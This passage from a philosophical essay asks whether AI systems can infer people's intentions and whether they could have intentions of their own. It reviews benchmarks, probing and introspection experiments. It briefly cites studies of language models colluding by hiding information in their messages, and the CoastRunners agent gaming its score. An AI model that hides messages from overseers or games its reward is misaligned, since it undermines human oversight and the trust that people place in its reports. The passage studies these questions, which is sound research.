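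Newer models have also narrowed the gap. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports results on CoreCognition, the larger benchmark that includes both of Gao and colleagues' tests.

| | Viewpoints | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 85% |
| Grok 4 | 67% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 86% |
| InternVL3-78B | 32% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 28% | 75% |
| People | 92% | 82% |
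| Guessing | 40% | 27% |

The two openly available models, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5, still did worse than guessing on viewpoints. GPT-5 did twice as well as guessing, so at least one model of this general kind has some of this ability. GPT-5's scores on viewpoints and intentions are five points apart, but the real gap is larger because guessing gets more of the viewpoint questions right. With a different prompt and a correction for guessing, GPT-5 scored 63 on viewpoints and 83 on intentions, while people scored 87 and 75.

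Gao and colleagues can still conclude, more modestly, that a system can answer many questions about what people in pictures intend without being able to work out what those people see. Neither test measures whether the system simulates those people's decisions.

### Beyond matched patterns

A model might also pass a test of intentions because the scene resembles training examples whose captions mention a purpose. This is Povinelli and Vonk's problem again, but here researchers can generate thousands of new test items and examine the model's internal workings.

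One way to test a model is to alter a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong. If Maxi watches through a glass door as his mother moves the chocolate, he will go to the cupboard. A model that has only learned the story from many retellings may still answer that he will go to the box.

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to viewpoints. They generated 15,000 images of a person in a room, seen from above, most with a symbol on the floor that reads differently when rotated, such as a 6 or a 9. Earlier work had suggested that GPT-4o could swap left and right for a person facing it but had no general method for taking another viewpoint, so they turned the person through the full circle. When asked what symbol the person saw, o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, was right 45% of the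 time if the person's orientation was within 45 degrees of the viewer's, 57% if the two were nearly opposite, and about 30% in between.

Adults answer such questions accurately at every angle, though they slow down as the angle grows. It is hard to see why o4-mini did better at half a turn than at a quarter turn if it was rotating the scene. A rule such as "if the person faces you, turn the symbol upside down" would explain the pattern much better. One could test goal inference the same way, by showing a model the same hand reaching for a mug that is full, empty or already broken and seeing whether its answer changes.

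Researchers can also look for the inferred mental state inside the network. They train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the network's internal activity as it processes a story. If the probe can predict a character's beliefs from this activity, the network contains that information in an accessible form. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes were more accurate with larger models and with models that had received further training, according to Nguyen's survey.

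The network might contain the information without using it, so researchers also shift its activity in the direction the probe has identified and check whether the answers change. According to Nguyen, such interventions significantly affected how well models answered questions about characters' beliefs, including false ones. The answers therefore seem to depend on something that tracks what characters believe. This could be an intervening variable of the kind Whiten described, and the evidence is much more direct than any available for chimpanzees. But it concerns beliefs in stories. Tracking something simpler than belief, such as Butterfill and Apperly's registering, might be enough to explain these results, and a model that tracked beliefs might still have no comparable way of tracking intentions.

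Researchers can also test whether a model acts on what it has inferred. Prunty and colleagues used a task in which a director sits on the far side of a set of shelves and asks for objects. Some compartments have opaque backs, so the director can't see what is in them. If he asks for the smallest star and that star is hidden from him, he must mean the smallest one he can see. The model therefore has to use what the director can see to infer which object he intends. The director may also ask for the leftmost object, specifying either his own point of view or the model's, so a model can't succeed by always swapping left and right.

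The models had difficulty with left and right specifically when the director spoke from his own point of view. They did better overall when Prunty and colleagues described the shelves in text, but the same pattern of errors remained, so trouble with images can't be the whole explanation. The models didn't reliably use the director's position to select the object, even though he had told them whose left he meant.

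*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 405B, could infer a person's goal and predict their next actions. The tests used videos of everyday activities filmed by people wearing cameras. Given enough context, most models identified the wearer's goal from three options more than 80% of the time, compared with nearly 90% for people. The best models identified the wearer's next actions from four options only about half the time, compared with 77% for people.

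Li and colleagues wrote the wrong options to largely serve the true goal as well. The results therefore don't show that the models had merely labelled the video with a goal they couldn't use. Knowing that a woman is collecting wheat into bundles doesn't reveal whether she will tie the next one or carry it away. The four people who took the test were presumably better than the models at noticing the details that distinguished the right option. A test of whether the models could use the goal would need to include actions that didn't serve it.

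### Programs as targets

In these tests the target is a person or stands in for one. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) instead asked language models to infer the goal of a simulated agent following a plan. In one set of problems, the agent stacks lettered blocks in a particular order. The model receives the rules, the starting position, a list of possible goals and some of the agent's actions. It has to give each goal a probability and name the most likely one, or several if they tie. Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included the true goal.

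They compared the models with a conventional program that uses landmarks, which are actions that any plan for a given goal must contain. The program calculates what fraction of each goal's landmarks appears among the observed actions and chooses the goal with the highest fraction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across four kinds of problem.

| | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
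|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 45 | 69 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 77 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 45 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 25 |

GPT-OSS's 67% looks better than it is, because it named almost five goals per problem at that stage, compared with 1.3 for the landmark program. Once it had seen every action, it named about as few goals as the program did.

GPT-4o inferred goals no better after seeing all of an agent's actions than after seeing a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on which goals seemed likely beforehand; in Bayesian terms, it hardly updated its prior. It was right every time on the simplest problems, which concern activities on a campus and have only two possible goals. On the hardest, which involve robots moving containers round a dock, it was right only about a quarter of the time, even after seeing every action.

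Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model that can run on a single computer, did much better than GPT-5.4. This may be because it wrote more, roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The instructions asked for the probabilities before the explanation, but GPT-OSS had probably already worked through the actions by then. GPT-5.4 might have done better if it had done the same. Qwen scored low partly because some of its replies were empty or garbled. It also sometimes rejected a sequence of actions as impossible, since the instructions hadn't mentioned that actions might be missing.

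Researchers can also make a model weigh the evidence step by step. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a method in which a language model lists an agent's possible preferences and then replaces the planner in inverse planning.

An agent that wants block P on top of block A has no human reason for wanting it, so a model can't infer this goal from what people usually want and has to follow the consequences of each move. GPT-OSS's results show that a model trained largely on human writing can do this for a target with no human concerns. However, every list of possible goals included the true one, which made the task much easier. The program that played CoastRunners by crashing its boat in circles would be a harder target. An observer who expected it to want what human players want would probably think it was just very bad at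 racing. To identify its goal, she would have to see the score as worth having for its own sake.

There is less direct evidence about how well language models predict each other's goals. Nguyen's survey cites studies in which models outplayed people at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and others in which models colluded by hiding information in their messages. Models that can do this presumably anticipate one another to some extent. But these results don't measure how accurately one model identified another's goal, and a model might win by making good moves without thinking about its opponents at all.

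Two copies of the same model should be well suited to simulation. One copy could predict how the other will approach a task by doing the task, much as Nichols and Stich suggested predicting a colleague's answer to a sum by doing the sum. This would stop working if somebody trained the other copy to pursue an unusual goal and the predicting copy had no information about it. The predicting copy could still simulate the other's planning very well, but it would start from the wrong goal.

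### The objection from human writing

Gauld and Shotter could accept every score reported here and still deny that any counts against their argument. The people who wrote the training data knew what intending is because they had done it. They wrote down what they meant to do, why they changed their minds and how it felt to fail, and they described other people with the same understanding. A model that learns from this writing relies indirectly on their first-person knowledge, so its success can't show that an observer could have reached the same understanding from regularities in behaviour alone.

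The success of language models at inferring goals shows little about how anyone could first have acquired the concept of intention. These models have read millions of explanations of why people do things, so their task is much easier than it would be for a child who learned about intentions only by watching people's movements.

The best reply is that the objection concerns where the information came from, whereas Gauld and Shotter's conclusion concerns what the observer must be like. The model has no access to the writers' experience of intending, only to its effects on their words, which are observable regularities like any others. If a model could come to understand intentions from these regularities, then a being could understand intentions without having learned what they are by acting, even if its teachers had learned that way. The model's value as a counterexample also depends on whether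 it can itself intend, which is a separate question.

Gauld and Shotter might answer that the model acquires a skill with words, not understanding, as people say of the surgeon who can't feel pain. But that answer would make the source of the training data irrelevant, because they would presumably say the same of a model that had learned by watching silent films. They would again be relying on the sixth premise, that only a being that can intend can know what kind of state an intention is, and the objection from human writing doesn't support that premise.

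Some systems also infer goals without being trained on text. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on the movements of artificial agents. Gusmão and colleagues describe GRNet, a network by Mattia Chiari and colleagues that learns from records of plans to predict an agent's goal from some of its actions. GRNet is fast and accurate but needs new training data for each kind of problem.

GenEA, a more recent model, comes closer to the ordinary scenes in which people judge one another. Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. GenEA plans with a simulated body. It chooses an action such as picking up a block, works out how the arms would move, and then simulates how gravity would affect the other blocks. It assigns a higher probability to plans that take less energy, and it infers goals by inverse planning.

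Sixty people saw a picture of a person's hand or hands on particular blocks and judged which of two arrangements the person was trying to build. In other trials, they saw the finished arrangement and judged which action had come first. GenEA's preferences matched people's judgments closely (r = 0.88), and significantly better than GPT-5's did. A version of GenEA without simulated gravity also matched them less well than the full model. People apparently expect a builder to save effort, when possible, by pulling out one block so that the others fall into place.

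GenEA learned nothing from human writing, but its designers, who know from their own lives how people move blocks, supplied the planner, the physics and the assumption that people save energy. Gauld and Shotter could argue that first-person knowledge entered the system through its engineers instead of its training data. That argument seems weak for the physics, but stronger for the choice of what counts as a goal. It is harder to apply to ToMnet, because its designers didn't label the agents' goals or give it a planner.

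However, these systems identified a favourite object, the end of a plan or an arrangement of blocks, which are goals in the weaker sense. None of them had to recognise a commitment. Language models were trained on text about people who keep to their plans when something better comes along, but the objection from human writing applies to them. To avoid this objection, researchers would have to train a model on recordings of what people do over months or years, with all speech and writing removed. They could then test whether it predicts that the man who means to retire to the coast will turn down the job in the city.

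## Whether an artificial system could have intentions of its own

A language model that understands people's intentions is a counterexample to Gauld and Shotter's argument only if it has no intentions of its own. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have an intention.

### Baker's argument that machines cannot act

In 1981 the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker argued that no machine could ever intend anything. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, sets out her argument in three premises, where "agent" means something that acts in its own right and not as an extension of its designer:

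1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Only something with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. Machines necessarily lack such a perspective.
4. So no machine can be an agent.

Baker took the second premise from Hector-Neri Castañeda's account of intention, on which intending to do something is being disposed to think "I shall do it" and to endorse the thought. No name or description can replace the "I". For example, Oedipus can sensibly order a search for the killer of Laius because he doesn't know that he is the killer. For the third premise, Baker argued that a computer only transforms information according to rules, and that a person can have any amount of third-person information about herself without having to realise that it is about her. She concluded that computers cannot lie, make promises or even try to avoid mistakes.

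Berkich thinks the second premise is too demanding even for people. A caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger might not escape if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. Davidson's account requires only a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way. Baker could object that the agent must still have a belief about herself, that her own action will bring about what she wants. Berkich answers that a creature can have a belief that is in fact about itself without thinking of itself as "I". Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers mapped the ground and chose their own routes. Berkich regards this as a very crude way of forming intentions, and grants that showing a computer can have beliefs at all would take further argument.

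The caveman example illustrates acting at once better than it illustrates planning. A man who means to retire to the coast in ten years has to expect that he himself will move, or he would have no reason to save. Even this may not require anything as rich as self-consciousness. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, borrows John Perry's example of noticing that somebody in a shop was leaving a trail of sugar, then realising that he was that person. Similarly, an AI system might know that systems of a certain kind should send regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of them. If it learns that it is and starts sending updates, it is using the information much as a person uses a thought about "me". Baker could say that the system still isn't conscious of its thoughts as its own, but she would then have to explain why intending requires that.

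Berkich argues against the third premise, saying that Baker's idea of programming was too narrow. She seems to have imagined something like a toy car whose route depends on notches cut in a disk. A machine that learns is more like a car that cuts new notches when it runs into things. Such a machine can get information its programmer never had, but sensors can deliver third-person information just as a programmer can. A better reply is that first-person and third-person information differ in how the machine uses them. A rover's map may mark both the rover and a rock, but the program uses the rover's position to work out the next turn of the wheels.

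Baker later moved somewhat closer to her critics' position. She distinguished a robust first-person perspective, which includes a concept of oneself, from a rudimentary one, which a dog shows when it goes back to dig up its bone. Berkich points out that a robot with only the rudimentary kind might be a minimal agent.

### Choice with commitment

On a functional account, intentions are whatever does the work of intentions. The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal version of Bratman's view in 1990, under the slogan that intention is choice with commitment. Their agent has a persistent goal when three things are true of it:

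- It wants a certain outcome to come about.
- It believes that the outcome has not come about yet.
- It will go on wanting the outcome at least until it believes that the outcome has come about or never will.

They also allowed a weaker commitment, which the agent may give up when its reason for the goal lapses. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it while believing that one is about to do it, a condition that excludes doing it by accident.

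Suppose a company asks a language model to move its records to a new database over three days. The model can run commands, read the results and keep notes. It decides to copy the customer records first. On the functional account, it intends to copy them if it looks for another way when the first attempt fails, avoids starting jobs that would lock the records, and stops once it believes the copy is complete. The account doesn't depend on what the model is made of or whether it feels anything. Its operators could test for the intention by telling the model that another team has already made the copy, or by offering it a more interesting task halfway through.

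Much of the commitment might lie in the model's notes. If somebody deleted the line about customer records and the model never returned to them, then the notes had been keeping it to its plan. This may not be a serious objection, since people rely on diaries, and one could treat the model and its notes as a single system. It would be more serious if the plan depended on trivial details. Ward reports that irrelevant features of a prompt can change what language models do, and a model that would have dropped the customer records if the instructions had used bullet points was hardly committed to copying them.

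For Dennett, a language model would have intentions if the intentional stance reliably predicted what it did. Others would want to find a state inside the model that represents the plan and controls what the model does. Engineers have long built programs that keep an explicit list of their intentions, chosen based on stored beliefs and desires. These programs satisfy the functional account more clearly than a language model does, but usually only for a narrow range of tasks.

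### Goals from a history of training

Patrick Butlin argues in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* (2022) that a system has goals only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet, a program that labels pictures, learned by comparing its labels with the correct ones. Its label for one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. DQN, a program that plays Atari games, learned from the score, and many of its moves were worth making only because of the moves they led to.

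DQN keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

R is the immediate reward, Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but taking the treasure behind it earns 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each error in full. The first time it plays, only its estimate for taking the treasure goes up, to 10. The next time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for opening the door is now 9, so the program will select it over an action that earns 3 points straight away.

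When a language model learns to predict existing text, its guesses don't change what comes next, so Butlin denies that a model with only this training is an agent, however well it writes about people's goals. But developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, including on multi-step tasks. Suppose they reward a model only when an entire database move succeeds, and it learns to make a backup first because attempts with backups succeeded more often. By Butlin's standard, the model then seems to make backups for a purpose.

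Oddly, the account implies that a second model trained simply to copy the first one's outputs would have no goals, even if it handled the customer records in exactly the same way. Butlin accepts this, and he also accepts that a perfect replica of a living person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. Someone who wants to predict what the second model will do next can reasonably ignore its lack of goals. Butlin offers the account only as one of minimal agency, and it does not cover commitment. We also cannot tell exactly what a system's goal is from its history, since, as Ward notes, a system that learns from a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal.

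### Living bodies and kept promises

Some philosophers think that only living things have motives of their own, because only they need to survive. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) reply in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that bacteria follow physical rules just as a program follows its instructions. This is true but seems to miss the point that a bacterium dies if it doesn't feed, whereas nothing much happens to the language model if the database move fails. A better reply is that people intend many things that do nothing for their survival, such as leaving their books to a library. A defender of the biological view would have to explain how such intentions depend on bodily needs, and why nothing else could support them.

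Botelho and colleagues also built a program that starts with no notion of its own goals. It reviews a record of its actions, works out which end states they could have been aiming at, and explains each action by how it contributed to them. The program can do this even if no goal was controlling its behaviour, so its explanation might be quite wrong. This is closer to Carruthers's self-interpretation than to knowing what one is doing by doing it.

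A body might matter for a different reason. Ward cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that animals developed a concept of themselves by having to distinguish the changes they caused from other changes around them. A model that only answers questions rarely has to do this, but one that runs a command and then finds a database table missing has to work out whether it deleted the table or someone else did.

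Shotter required a robot to be answerable to others for what it had said. If a company's model made a promise on Monday, the company could remind it on Wednesday, and the model might apologise and keep its word. If it didn't, customers would blame the company, and the model would lose nothing. A model with a good enough memory may therefore be accountable in the sense that it can answer for its promises and try to keep them, but not in the sense of having to bear the consequences.

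### A rhyme chosen before the line

Experiments on poetry provide some of the best evidence that a language model can have an internal state that works like an intention. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of it from parts called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

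Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. For example, one couplet about moonlight ended "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

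The chosen end shaped the steps towards it, as an intention would. But having "rabbit" and "habit" active together looks more like considering two options than having settled on one. The experiment also didn't test whether the model would stick to its choice when something better came up, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which an internal state causes a particular later word, from backward planning, in which it also causes earlier words that lead up to that word. The study tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A model that is about to call someone an accountant has to write "an" first. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80%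 of the cases that required it, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the coming word made "an" less likely, which suggests that these models plan backwards over a word or two.

Language models hardly adjusted their wording to suit a coming rhyme over a whole line of verse. When Hanna and Ameisen injected a new rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models used it about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary success rate of about 60%. But the words they wrote before the rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

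*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found none in four models with at most 2.6 billion. Jacopin replaced everything a model had computed at the line break with what it computed for a poem that needed a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to read a future rhyme from a model's internal state even if the model doesn't use that information to write the line.

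All these models are small or old by current standards, and planning seems to increase with size. Still, planning a rhyme means looking only a few words ahead, and a model moving a database over three days would do most of its planning in writing. Researchers could use similar experiments to test whether such a written plan has any influence, by changing the plan, or the internal state that goes with it, and seeing whether the model's next commands change to match.

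### Predicting oneself

A system could have states like these without knowing anything about them, but Gauld and Shotter's argument also requires it to know from the inside what intending is. Several experiments have tested whether language models know anything about themselves that an outside observer would not.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained the model Llama 70B to predict its own responses to hypothetical situations, and trained GPT-4o to predict Llama's responses. Llama's predictions were more accurate than GPT-4o's, and every other model they tested also predicted itself better than a different model did (p < 0.01). They concluded that each model has some access to itself that other models lack.

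Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a reply by Song and colleagues, who found that models are good at predicting any model that resembles them. A model resembles itself most, and once Song and colleagues allowed for this, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could judge the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) at which they had written a sentence. The models did no better than chance, and no better than when they judged another model's sentences. More favourably, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help to predict that behaviour better than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones, though similarity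 could account for some of this too.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that a model might predict its response to a situation by working out how to respond, without needing to represent its own states. The objection is fair if introspection means looking inwards, but Gauld and Shotter need the kind of knowledge that Gordon and Anscombe described, which comes from deciding what to do.

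Even so, Binder's results are not evidence of this kind of knowledge. The model made its prediction in one conversation and gave its response in another, so it wasn't carrying out anything it had decided. It had correctly predicted how it tends to respond, which an observer could also do. A more relevant test would be to ask a model what it will do next in a task it is already working on, then check whether it does that because it said so.

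A model's account of how it does something can also be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the one. Shotter's typists, though, knew that they were typing without knowing quite how they did it.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey came closer to testing whether a model knows what it meant to do. A model read a sentence and had to answer with the word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test but injected the pattern of activity for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. The model then denied meaning to say "bread" less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

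Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching word reduced the denials more than injecting an unrelated word, and injecting the matching word after the answer had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to have relied on what it had computed before the answer, and not only on whether "bread" fitted the sentence. The effect was clearest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.

Lindsey suggests that the model checks its earlier intentions. Alternatively, the injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" later looked like a natural answer. The model would then be reporting what it had been thinking about, not what it had decided to say. In either case, the model was wrong, because it had never chosen the word. It was in much the same position as Joe, who said he was going to get a Coke. However, a person with a false memory of deciding something would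 make the same mistake, and most people's memories of their decisions are presumably true.

In another experiment, Lindsey told models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they noticed any. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named about 20% of the injected concepts, and it reported none in 100 trials without an injection. Singh and colleagues tried a similar experiment on four other models, but sometimes injected nothing and used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept. The models often mistook this for an injection. They may have noticed only that something was odd, which wouldn't require them to represent their own states. This objection applies less to the test with "bread", because an injected word is equally foreign to the model whether or not it matches the answer.

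Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can notice that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters could identify the concept to some extent. The model detected 0.3% of injections at first, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Perfect identification would have carried about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common.

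These results suggest that models have some limited access to their own states. They are much weaker evidence that a model knows its intentions in the way Gauld and Shotter had in mind. To know them in that way, the model would have to decide to do something, know what it was doing because it had decided to do it, and be able to recognise a failure as a failure to do what it intended.

### Intentions unlike ours

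Even if a model did have intentions and knew them by acting, it could still misread people. It might abandon a plan without losing anything, or run twenty copies of itself and keep the one that did best. Its commitments might last no longer than its notes. If it judged people by its own case, it might expect the man who intends to retire to the coast to take the job in the city as soon as the salary was high enough.

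Gauld and Shotter could reply that the model understands that the man has an intention and is wrong only about how firm it is, as an impulsive person can be about a stubborn friend. This seems right if the difference is small. But on Peacocke's account, to attribute a mental state to somebody is to take him to be in a state with the same role as one's own. If the model's "intentions" never resisted reconsideration, their role would be closer to that of a passing preference. The model would then attribute a passing preference to the man, and it could not learn from its own case what an intention like his is.

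A model that has read enough about retirement may well predict correctly that the man will refuse the job. It might do this without drawing on its own intentions, which would then add nothing to its understanding of his. Researchers could investigate this by training two copies of a model on tasks that involve no people, rewarding one for sticking to its plans and the other for switching whenever a better option appeared. They would then ask each copy what the man will do. If the second copy were more inclined to say that he will take the job, and the two still agreed about matters unrelated to plans, the copies would probably be basing their predictions on how they treat their own plans.
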